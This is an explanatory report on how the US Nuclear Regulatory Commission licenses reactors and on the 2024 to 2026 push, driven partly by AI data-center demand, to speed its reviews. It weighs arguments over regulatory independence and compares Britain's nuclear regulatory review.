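# AI power demand, nuclear safety regulators and the lessons for AI oversight

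## How the United States licenses reactors, and what changed from 2024 to 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Five commissioners lead it, and a staff of engineers, scientists and lawyers reviews applications. It opened in 1975, taking over the safety work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Since May 2025 the White House has pressed the NRC to approve reactors faster, partly to supply electricity to the data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. Some supporters of the push regard the NRC as the main reason the country builds so few reactors. Others want the agency to decide faster but stay free of political direction. Critics argue that the rush to power AI is weakening nuclear safety rules. The dispute is relevant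 to AI oversight because the agencies and institutes that check AI systems face a similar demand for speed.

AI companies want nuclear power because data centers need a great deal of electricity around the clock, and reactors can supply it. American plants have reached capacity factors above 90 percent, meaning that they generate more than 90 percent of what they would if they ran at full power all year, and they emit no carbon dioxide while running. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of NRC reform from the think tank Energy Innovation Reform Project, describe data center developers as a force behind efforts to get more power from existing plants. Owners plan to raise the output of running reactors by a combined 2.4 gigawatts between 2025 and 2032, and are working to reopen closed plants in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa.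 Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, a Reuters report, lists electric vehicles and crypto mining alongside data centers as sources of demand.

### How an application moves through the NRC

The NRC's licensing routes are known by their part numbers in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 50, the original route, requires a construction permit before building a reactor and an operating license before running it. Part 52 offers both in one combined license. Part 53, in force since April 2026, is open to reactors of any type, whereas Parts 50 and 52 were developed around light-water reactors, the water-cooled kind that makes up today's commercial fleet.

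Most developers start talking to the NRC staff well before they apply. They explain the design, and the staff point out what the application will have to prove. The NRC bills by the hour. Developers of advanced reactors now pay a reduced rate, which was $148 per staff hour in fiscal year 2025, less than half the normal rate. Some developers first build a test reactor under the Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear power and can authorize such reactors without an NRC license. Since December 2025, NRC staff have been allowed to observe parts of that process if the developer invites them. Longstreth and colleagues point out that neither DOE approval nor successful operation at a DOE site is enough for a commercial license.

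Once the application is in, the staff do two reviews. In the safety review, they check the design, the site and the applicant's analysis of possible accidents, and write up their findings in a safety evaluation. The environmental review follows the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. A recent rule lets an applicant rely on a generic environmental statement if the project falls within certain limits, such as those on size and location.

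The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts whose roots go back to 1947, then gives a second opinion. It has traditionally reviewed every reactor application, including those for familiar designs. It advises the commissioners but cannot block a license. The committee also comments on new rules. In a letter on the NRC's proposed reactor licensing rule, it supported the proposal "at a high level" and attached detailed comments.

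Members of the public can challenge an application in a contested hearing. A person or group with a stake in the project files a "contention", a specific claim that the application falls short. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges inside the NRC, decides whether to admit the contention. If it does, it takes evidence and rules on the claim, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners. These hearings often took years. A construction permit requires a hearing even when nobody objects. In this "mandatory hearing", the commissioners check whether the staff reviewed the application properly, then vote on the permit.

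Once it has the permit, the company can build. To get the operating license, it must submit its final design. The staff and the ACRS then review the plant again, and the public has another chance to ask for a hearing. The process can take very different amounts of time, even at one site. Unit 1 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania got its construction permit in June 1970 and its operating license in July 1976. Unit 2 got its permit in May 1974 and its license in August 1987, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and the stricter requirements that followed. Those thirteen years include construction, so they do not measure how long the NRC took.

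The NRC inspects a reactor for as long as it runs. After Three Mile Island, the agency began stationing two resident inspectors at every plant. Since 2000 it has used the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades each problem by its importance for safety and scales the agency's response to match. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025, compared with 73 in 2024.

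### Capture, political control and independence

Arguments about the NRC often confuse two ways a regulator can go wrong, regulatory capture and political control. A captured regulator consistently favors the interests of the industry it regulates over the public's. Under political control, elected leaders or their staff direct the regulator's decisions, which may or may not serve the industry. A regulator is independent if it can decide safety questions, in law and in practice, without direction from the industry or from elected leaders and their staff.

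The NRC's history suggests that industry capture and political control can each occur without the other. In 1997 Congress's own auditors, the General Accounting Office, faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants and failing to make their owners correct safety deficiencies. Such leniency fits the description of capture, though it does not prove it. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, elected leaders steered the regulator in a direction the industry disliked. Congress pressed the NRC to put the safety of existing reactors ahead of new licenses and to rewrite its emergency preparedness requirements. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, and in a 1981 survey plant operators protested that the stream of new orders distracted them from running their plants safely.

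By this definition, political control of the NRC has grown since 2025, because the agency now sends its draft rules to the White House for review. Judging whether the NRC has also begun to favor the industry requires separate evidence.

### The ADVANCE Act and the orders of May 2025

The push for speed began in Congress, with support from both parties. A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), required the NRC to write the new licensing route that became Part 53. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 let the NRC hire more freely, cut the fees for advanced reactor applicants until September 2030, and required a new mission statement under which the agency would not "unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy. The NRC adopted that statement on January 24, 2025. Under the old one, the agency was to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health".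 Under the new one, it protects public health and safety "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology, which makes deployment part of its mission.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order (EO) 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), deals with the NRC itself. It names artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear energy can power, and it sets a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. Its best-known clause gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most 12 to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Each period starts at the first required step and should stop only if the applicant fails to do its part. Caps on the hourly fees the NRC can collect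 are meant to enforce these limits, since the agency could not charge for work beyond the cap.

Other clauses of the order concern the substance of regulation. The NRC must reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose with no safe level. It must also reconsider the related requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It must base its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks", limit its power to demand design changes once construction has begun, trim its inspection program and security rules, and streamline public hearings. For designs that DOE or the military has already tested, the NRC is to focus its review "solely" on risks from the new commercial use. The order also calls for staff cuts, with an exception for work such as new reactor licensing, and reduces the ACRS to the minimum that the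 law allows. These provisions apply only as far as existing law permits. An executive order cannot repeal the Atomic Energy Act, so the ACRS and the mandatory hearing still exist.

The order gave the NRC nine months, until February 23, 2026, to propose a rewrite of its regulations and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to make it final.

EO 14301, signed the same day, covers test reactors under DOE. It set up a pilot program for reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of having three reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. It also directed DOE to speed up its reviews so that a qualified test reactor could be running within two years of a substantially complete application. In February 2026 DOE exempted such projects from full environmental review. The White House also fired NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

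### Which rules were final by the deadline

NRC rules now go through more steps than they used to. The agency drafts a proposal and sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that supports nuclear power, OIRA has held NRC rules for 70 days on average. The public then gets about 30 days to comment, sometimes 45. The NRC answers the comments, and OIRA reviews the rule again before it becomes final. If the agency expects nobody to oppose a change, it can issue a "direct final rule", which takes effect automatically unless someone files a significant adverse comment.

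The NRC missed the first deadline almost entirely. By February 23, 2026 it had published some procedural changes and a package of amendments called the Sunset Rule, but it did not begin publishing the ordinary proposals until March. The biggest came on July 1, when the agency announced a rewrite of reactor licensing, oversight and siting. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) puts the length at 553 pages. A second set of changes to licensing and oversight followed on September 11, according to Newsroom America. By then the NRC was "nearly done" with proposing rules, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*.

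In March, NRC officials still said they were on target for November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The table compares the proposal dates the agency planned that month, listed in its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, with what happened. The last two columns come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which draws on the NRC's planning pages as of September 1.

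| Rule | Planned proposal (2026) | Actual proposal (2026) | Expected final rule (2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | May 18 | June 26 | January 12 |
| Microreactors | March 23 | May 1 | January 26 |
| Environmental reviews under NEPA | April 9 | July 7 | February 8 |
| Radiation protection | April 30 | July 15 | February 17 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | April 20 | July 16 | February 26 |

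Each proposal came out about six to thirteen weeks late, and on this schedule all five final rules would miss the deadline. At least seven more, on subjects such as medical uses of radiation, low-level waste and the September licensing changes, were expected on March 31, 2027. These dates are forecasts, but NRC Chairman Ho Nieh also told Reuters in September that the overhaul would run "well into next year".

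The rules that the NRC finished on time were mostly procedural. The first final rule under the order appeared on November 26, 2025 and, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) explains, removed rules of practice that the agency considered redundant or inconsistent with statute. The Sunset Rule, which amended 39 parts of the regulations, took effect on January 8, 2026, except for its change to the requirement to assess aircraft impacts. The NRC (2026) withdrew that change because commenters had objected, then finished it as a separate rule in April. Rules on public records, fees and foreign ownership of reactors followed between March and July. Another rule, in force since May 15, loosened the mandatory hearing by dropping a list of specific environmental findings.

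The NRC also finished Part 53 well before the deadline, releasing it on March 30 and making it effective on April 29 (NRC 2026). But the rule implements NEIMA, and work on it began in 2020, so it is poor evidence of what the order achieved.

Two rules from October matter more for new reactors. One, finalized on October 22, lets a commercial applicant cite a design's earlier authorization by DOE or the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) as proof that its safety features work. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which carries the agency's announcement, calls it the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. It was not the first final rule under the order. The rule is more cautious than the order's word "solely" suggests, because applicants must still show how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC regulations and account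 for any change in the design, the site or the hazards.

The other, announced on October 30, changes how contested hearings work. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes three tracks, and most cases are meant to end in about a year. A hearing will now start soon after the board admits a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application, instead of after they finish.

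On November 12, the NRC announced a direct final rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) to safety-significant issues, such as those in "truly novel or noteworthy" designs, a phrase taken from the order. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless someone files a significant adverse comment, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). That means late January 2027 at the earliest. Comments are open until December 17. In *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, published in an investment newsletter, Gayed (2026) counts 85 license renewals that would no longer need the committee's review.

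When the November deadline passed, the NRC had rewritten its hearing rules, but its rules on radiation, siting, security and environmental review were still at the proposal stage. As an interim step, the agency has already put the order's 12- and 18-month periods into its *NEIMA Milestone Schedules of Requested Activities of the Commission*. These milestones run only to the staff's final safety evaluation, while the order's periods run to the final decision on the application, including hearings. For now, the staff are working to the faster schedule under mostly unchanged technical requirements.

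## The case that the regulator was the obstacle

The argument for deadlines and fee caps starts with a count of reactors. According to EO 14300, published in the Federal Register, the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later finished. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. In the order, President Trump blames the agency, accusing it of having "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" with too little regard for the cost, and of drawing out reviews to collect more hourly fees. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), attributes the failure to an "overly risk-averse culture".

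Many people in and around the nuclear industry see the regulator as the obstacle. ProPublica names Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, venture capitalists who support Trump and have investments in nuclear energy, among the most powerful proponents of this view. In Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands*, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming recalls that the NRC's attitude was to "say no to everything". Three reactor companies, including the start-up Valar Atomics, sued the NRC to have a state-level regulator oversee their reactors instead. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear nonprofit, makes a more measured version of the case.

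### Blame for accidents, none for missing plants

Congress will question NRC officials if a reactor they approved has an accident, but nobody questions them about a reactor they never approved. The Breakthrough Institute's *Advanced Nuclear is Good for the World* concludes that officials protect themselves best by avoiding even trivial risks, although an imperfect reactor can still do less harm than the coal plant it replaces. In the R Street Institute's *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, the energy analyst Josiah Neeley adds that the easiest way to prevent meltdowns is to have no new plants, and that the agency has no incentive to allow any.

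The accusation about fees is weaker. Breakthrough points out that about 90 percent of the NRC's budget comes from the companies it regulates, so longer reviews bring in more money. But the largest part of the budget comes from annual fees on power reactors, so an agency that wanted revenue would have reason to want more reactors running.

Incentives can also tempt officials without determining what they do, and Breakthrough's own comparisons suggest that officials can resist. The Federal Aviation Administration takes the blame for crashes, yet it came to accept composite materials in place of aluminum. The Food and Drug Administration, usually wary of new vaccines, authorized the Covid vaccines quickly. If the NRC behaved differently, something other than incentives must explain why.

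Adam Stein, who directs Breakthrough's work on nuclear innovation, argues in *The NRC’s Problem Isn’t Caution. It’s Architecture* that the problem lies in how the commission makes decisions. He reports that commissioners have taken much longer to vote since about 2016 and now meet their own timeliness goals in only a small minority of cases. The commission needs three members for a quorum, so when it has only three, any one of them can stall a decision by not voting. Commissioners also had no agreed way to weigh nuclear power's benefits to society. For decades the agency reasoned that it could not consider those benefits because it was not allowed to promote nuclear power. NRC lawyers still argued this after the ADVANCE Act, until the commissioners voted for the new mission statement.

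Stein would rule out any proposal that fails on safety, security or legal compliance, and have commissioners openly compare the rest on cost, predictability and benefits. This would require no change in standards or personnel, whereas EO 14300 orders changes in both. Others would go much further than the order. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, writes that "the only good NRC is a dead NRC" unless regulators' incentives match the welfare of society.

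### Deaths from other fuels

Supporters of this view also count the harm done by the energy sources used in place of nuclear power. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths, oil 18, gas 3 and nuclear power 0.03. Wind (0.04) and solar (0.02) are about as safe as nuclear, so the argument holds only where fossil fuels are used instead.

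In the United States, gas filled much of the gap. Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026) reports that nuclear output has stayed at roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year since 2006, and the second part of the series shows that gas generation has more than tripled since 2000. The relevant ratio is therefore closer to the 100 to 1 for gas against nuclear than to the 800 to 1 for coal.

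These figures are still in use, but the research behind them is old. As of May 2026, Our World in Data's *Death rates per unit of electricity production* (2020) still took its fossil fuel rates from a 2007 study of European power plants. Newer research on air pollution suggests that the true world averages could be four to nine times higher. The nuclear rate is an assumed 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, divided by the world's nuclear electricity output from 1965 to 2021. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, but even ten times as many deaths there would raise the nuclear rate only to about 0.07.

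*National analysis of cancer mortality and proximity to nuclear power plants* (2026) poses a harder challenge. It found higher cancer mortality in US counties closer to nuclear plants, with proximity associated with about 4,266 deaths a year among people aged 65 and over between 2000 and 2018. If the plants caused those deaths, American nuclear power would kill about five people per terawatt-hour, more than gas. But the study used distance from plants as a stand-in for exposure, and its results don't establish causation. Counties near plants may differ in other ways that affect cancer rates.

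Low death rates under strict regulation do not prove that looser regulation would be equally safe. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* answers that Three Mile Island did not detectably harm anyone, even though the plant lacked the safety systems that the NRC required afterward. About two million people nearby received an average dose of 2 millirem, a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. This evidence comes from one accident, in which the containment building held.

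### Rules written for another kind of reactor

Start-ups have a more practical complaint, which is that some of the NRC's rules for large water-cooled plants make little sense for the small reactors they want to mass-produce. ProPublica's examples are rules on fence heights, applied to a reactor buried underground, and a minimum number of operators per reactor, where one crew could run a cluster of small units with modern controls. Roll Call quotes NRC Chairman Nieh saying the agency's new approach is about "adapting to new technologies".

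Breakthrough sees the Long Mott project in Texas as an example of rules that fit better. Dow and the reactor company X-energy plan four small reactors at an existing industrial site there. The NRC did a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews* (2026), Stein calls the shorter assessment the correct level of review. The safety review was still to come. Few people dispute that new designs need different rules, and Congress ordered Part 53 for that reason in 2019. The complaint about the old rules therefore gives only limited support to the deadlines and staff cuts of 2025.

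### China, AI and learning by building

The argument became more urgent when its proponents linked it to the AI race with China. On this view, a country that cannot build reactors quickly risks losing ground in AI as well as in energy. *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), a conversation published by Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, ties AI and nuclear power to American leadership. Pielke calculates that China's nuclear generation has grown by almost 800 percent in two decades, reaching 62 percent of the American total in 2025.

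Nieh makes a national security case in the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance* (2026), warning that allies will buy Chinese reactors, and accept the geopolitical consequences, if the United States cannot deliver. He says he feels no pressure from the administration and calls the urgency "purpose". In *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, Acharya (2026) reports a similar answer to critics who say the NRC has lost its independence: the agency is not isolating itself "from the needs and interests of the country". The AI part of the argument depends on reactors arriving soon enough to help power data centers.

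On this view, the remedies in the orders follow from the diagnosis. A deadline gives the agency a reason to decide sooner, and a fee cap removes any reward for a long review. Test reactors address what Stein described to ProPublica as a "missing link in the innovation cycle", because developers had few sites and no easy license for trying out a design. Supporters think it safer to find a design's faults in a small test reactor than in a commercial fleet. In the Washington Examiner's *Small nuclear reactors could be operational by 2030, chief regulator says* (2026), Nieh describes the method as "build it, see how it works, improve it", and only then sell it commercially. But a reactor that has only reached criticality, as Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 did in June 2026, provides little evidence about how a design would perform over years at full power.

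### How much of the cost was regulation?

The main objection is that American companies stopped building reactors because they cost too much and gas was cheap. Supporters reply that regulation made reactors expensive. An essay on the website of Andreessen's firm, a16z, blames regulatory demands for the growing number of engineers, inspectors and managers on nuclear projects.

The best evidence for that reply comes from the 1970s and 1980s. Breakthrough cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which compared American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group's median costs, excluding interest, were 2.8 times as high, and its reactors took 2.2 times as long to build. Costs had already risen by about 25 percent after the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, in which a federal appeals court applied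 NEPA to reactor licensing. Brian Potter, in IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), cites a 1980 estimate that new regulation raised plant costs by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

Much of the damage came from changing the rules during construction. Crews tore out finished work, and other crews waited while engineers redesigned the surrounding parts. Potter also notes that some of the new rules dealt with real dangers. Designers had not considered earthquakes, for example, until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault. A comparison of plants before and after an accident cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of everything else that changed in those years.

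Two later studies tried to separate the causes of rising costs. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) broke the cost of a standard plant into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision, made up 72 percent of the increase from 1976 to 1987. Regulation contributed to these costs, but so did poor planning and low morale. The researchers then modeled one component, the containment building, from design drawings. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff interfering directly with construction. Potter treats that 30 percent as a minimum for whole plants, which goes beyond the study, because the direct costs it modeled were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

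*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two modeled versions of the same plant entering service in 1987, one with typical construction experience and one built unusually well. The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more in 1987 dollars, including financing, and took 26 months longer.

| Who caused it | Share of extra cost | Share of delay |
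|---|---|---|
| Design and management team | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Nuclear regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The estimate of the regulator's share could be too low, because both plants were subject to 1980s rules and the model leaves out whatever those rules added to both. It could also be too high, because Forsyth and colleagues assume that the regulator caused all the rework that resulted from incomplete designs.

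The problems at the most recent American project, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, seem to have come mostly from management. The reactors came in more than $16 billion over estimate and seven years late, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Pielke, drawing on a DOE report, blames components that failed tests at rates of 40 to 80 percent, late modules, too little engineering before construction began, and an inexperienced workforce. The NRC also contributed. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval, it required the company to redesign the reactor's containment building to withstand aircraft strikes.

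Even a much cheaper reactor would have struggled against gas. Kemp and Van Doren (2022), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calculated that nuclear power would have needed a carbon tax of about $196 a ton in 2020 to compete with an efficient gas plant. With construction costs 55 percent lower, it would still have needed a tax of about $51 a ton and high gas prices. In the model by Forsyth and colleagues, removing the regulator's entire share of the overrun would cut the typical plant's cost by less than 12 percent. Nieh himself blames the collapse of the last nuclear revival, in the 2000s, on "three F's": fracking, the financial crisis and Fukushima.

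The regulator was one of several obstacles, and it did most of its damage by changing requirements while plants were under construction. This research supports EO 14300's limit on such changes more strongly than the order's 18-month deadline, which speeds up a decision made before most of the money is spent.

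## The case for faster licensing under an independent regulator

Many advocates of nuclear power agree that the NRC has been too slow but don't want the White House to run it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance and the Energy Innovation Reform Project take this position, as do several former NRC commissioners and senior staff. *NRC Reform, The Right Way* (Ahn, Price and Parker, 2025), from the center-left think tank Third Way, calls for a "trustworthy, efficient, and globally respected" regulator. Judi Greenwald, who leads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, told a House subcommittee that the general thrust of the four executive orders was "quite positive", but she also warned that losing public trust in the NRC would set the industry back (*Testimony of Judi Greenwald*, 2026).

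Greenwald uses "independence" to mean that the NRC is separate from the agencies that promote nuclear power, that the president cannot fire its commissioners without cause, and that it writes rules without White House review. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted after the Chernobyl accident, also requires separating regulation from promotion. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) wants only "technical experts" to write and review the rules.

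### Investors, foreign buyers and the public

A reactor takes years to build and decades to pay for itself, so investors need rules that outlast the president who backed them. In February 2026, Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy held a roundtable of former NRC commissioners and senior staff, who spoke anonymously. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) reports that one participant pointed out that a later president could rescind all of the 2025 orders. Longstreth and colleagues compare the NRC with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose approach changes sharply with the party in the White House. They argue that new rules help developers only if the rules last, which requires broad political agreement.

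This argument fits the evidence on construction costs, since changing requirements caused much of the increase in the 1970s and 1980s. But once the NRC finishes rewriting its rules, they may outlast the executive orders behind them. A president can cancel an order with a signature, while a final rule stays in force until the agency completes another rulemaking.

Independence may also help American companies sell reactors abroad, because foreign governments treat an NRC license as a seal of approval. One roundtable participant recalled that American officials on missions to other countries would ask early on whether the local regulator was truly independent. Those officials would find the question harder to ask if the NRC were not independent itself. Nieh cites competition with China for exports as a reason to license faster. Buyers probably care about both independence and speed. The evidence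 that a less independent NRC would reduce sales is mostly testimony from people who used to work there, not lost contracts.

Public support could be slow to return after an accident. Confidence in Japan's regulator and nuclear industry collapsed after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Japan set up new institutions to reassure the public, but a roundtable participant noted that restarting just a quarter of the reactors that had been running at the start of 2011 still took years. Another participant blamed a regulator that had never been strong or independent. The accident would have shaken confidence under any regulator, so Japan's experience cannot show how much the regulator's weakness contributed. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Making Nuclear Regulatory Reform Durable* cites research linking acceptance of nuclear power to trust in the regulator's competence and goodwill.

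Longstreth and colleagues also warn that too much reform at once can slow an agency down. The NRC has been working on more than 25 rules while reorganizing its offices and preparing for a surge of applications. NRC staff and the companies they regulate must learn each new system before it saves any time. The delay in the 2026 proposals is consistent with this warning, although White House review caused part of it.

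Longstreth and colleagues prefer "narrowly targeted adjustments" to sweeping change, and their best example is Part 52, the combined license. The NRC created it partly to keep companies from finishing a plant and then learning that it needed changes before it could run. Vogtle 3 and 4 were the first reactors to use it. During construction, the builders found that the new design needed 180 small changes, and each one had to go through the NRC's amendment process. Longstreth and colleagues also distrust arbitrary deadlines, because understaffed agencies have got around time limits on environmental reviews by delaying the official start of the review.

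### Reforms that leave the safety review in place

The reforms this group supports would mostly remove steps around the technical review without changing the review itself. Longstreth and colleagues would abolish mandatory hearings. In 2024 the agency began holding these hearings on paper, which should cut their length in half. If Congress ended them, the staff would still review each application, and anyone with a stake in the project could still ask for a contested hearing, but the commissioners would lose a formal occasion to check the staff's work.

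The group would also let the ACRS, the NRC's outside review committee, skip familiar designs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance interviewed regulators and current and former committee members, and concluded that the committee's reviews of light-water reactors were too long and generally not useful, but that its reviews of new designs were valuable. Skipping familiar designs would give the committee more time to review new ones.

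Cutting fees would mainly save developers money rather than time. Longstreth and colleagues want taxpayers to cover more of the NRC's budget because many applicants are now start-ups with little capital. Lower fees would do less to discourage premature applications, so the researchers would have the NRC set clear criteria for prioritizing applications. Taxpayer funding may not make the agency more independent. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut its budget by a third unless it changed its approach to regulation.

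More staff would speed up reviews, and Longstreth and colleagues ask for higher pay and better training to replace the more than 10 percent of the workforce that left in the first year of Trump's second term. The group also wants the NRC to share draft rules with the public again, as it did before White House review began. Companies and critics could then catch mistakes early, and the agency would be less likely to have to propose a rule twice. Shorter environmental assessments would also save time, and the group argues that they would not weaken safety, because NEPA only requires agencies to disclose environmental effects, while the Atomic Energy Act sets the safety standard.

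Longstreth and colleagues are more doubtful about changing the ALARA rule on radiation doses. The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year. They suggest that these savings may be too small to justify the possible loss of public confidence.

The NRC has already sped up some reviews under its existing rules. Greenwald reports that the review of Hermes 1, a test reactor planned by Kairos Power, took about two years, while the review of Hermes 2 took 16 months and used 60 percent fewer resources. The agency also finished reviewing a TerraPower construction permit application in 18 months instead of the expected 27. Greenwald attributes this to good early contact between the staff and the company, but acknowledges that the executive orders also helped. Hermes 2 is better evidence for the alliance's position because its permit came in 2024, before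 the orders. But the staff already knew the technology from Hermes 1, so a company with an unfamiliar design should not expect the same savings.

Congress has taken up several of these ideas. In November 2026 the House passed six nuclear bills, summarized in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. One would end uncontested hearings, another would let the ACRS decline routine reviews, a third would raise the pay limit for senior NRC staff by 10 percent, and a fourth would require DOE to publish its decisions on nuclear facilities within 24 hours. The other two, on uranium enrichment and fuel reprocessing, passed 394 to 3 and 397 to 2, according to Keith (2026), in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*. Each bill would also have to pass the Senate to become law.

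### Britain's nuclear review

Britain has attempted a similar program. In February 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to make civil and military nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. Its remit covered safety, environmental and planning rules, but not nuclear security or fusion. The economist John Fingleton led it and took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given.

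*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton) concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. As many as six regulators could oversee a single defense project, with none in the lead. Regulators made costly decisions out of proportion to the risk, and the law put procedure ahead of results. EO 14300 mainly blames the NRC, but Fingleton also blamed indecisive government departments and an industry with so little competition that it had little reason to cut costs.

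The Fingleton review mentions data centers as a future source of demand and warns that Britain cannot be "an AI and technology superpower" without leading in advanced nuclear technology. Its case does not depend on AI demand, however, and it gives more weight to energy security, climate targets and the nuclear deterrent.

The review made 47 recommendations. The main one was to create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would make the final decision on major questions. The chief nuclear inspector would preside over its five full-time members, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill*. Fingleton also proposed merging the military nuclear safety regulator into the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's main nuclear regulator, and recommended that operators write safety cases for their own use instead of as paperwork for the regulator. A safety case is a structured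 argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough to operate.

The government accepted all 47 recommendations and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027. In the UK Government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), Starmer says "This is not deregulation". The government kept the legal dose limits and the linear no-threshold model, which EO 14300 told the NRC to reconsider. It objected to guidance that sets targets far below those limits. The ONR's target for the public's dose from a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, while the average person in Britain receives 2.6 from all sources.

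Britain is only a partial example of reform under an independent regulator. The government plans to give the ONR a legal objective to promote economic growth, climate and national security goals. It also asked an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry and said it would take further action if the result fell short of what the review intended. Both steps give ministers more influence over safety decisions, though the new objective at least has to go through Parliament.

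The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament opposes the plan. Its general secretary, Sophie Bolt, argues in Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) that the plan will make the industry more dangerous and calls it "disturbingly similar" to Trump's treatment of the NRC. Her comparison leaves out the dose limits that Britain kept, but the ONR's new objective partly supports it.

Most of what Britain had changed by late 2026 was administrative. The ONR had become the interim lead regulator, but in September it was still waiting for Parliament to create the commission (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). The ONR had issued a policy on how inspectors should use examples of good practice, and it planned to publish revised safety assessment principles in December. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for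 British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. In November the government's target was still the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

That month, British regulators and industry leaders replied jointly to the Chancellor, the finance minister, who had asked them to deal with "excessive risk aversion". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026) reports their warning that Britain risks "an energy security gap" without urgent reform. Longstreth and colleagues argue that a regulator must be visibly independent, which is harder when it makes joint appeals with the companies it inspects.

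### Objections from both sides

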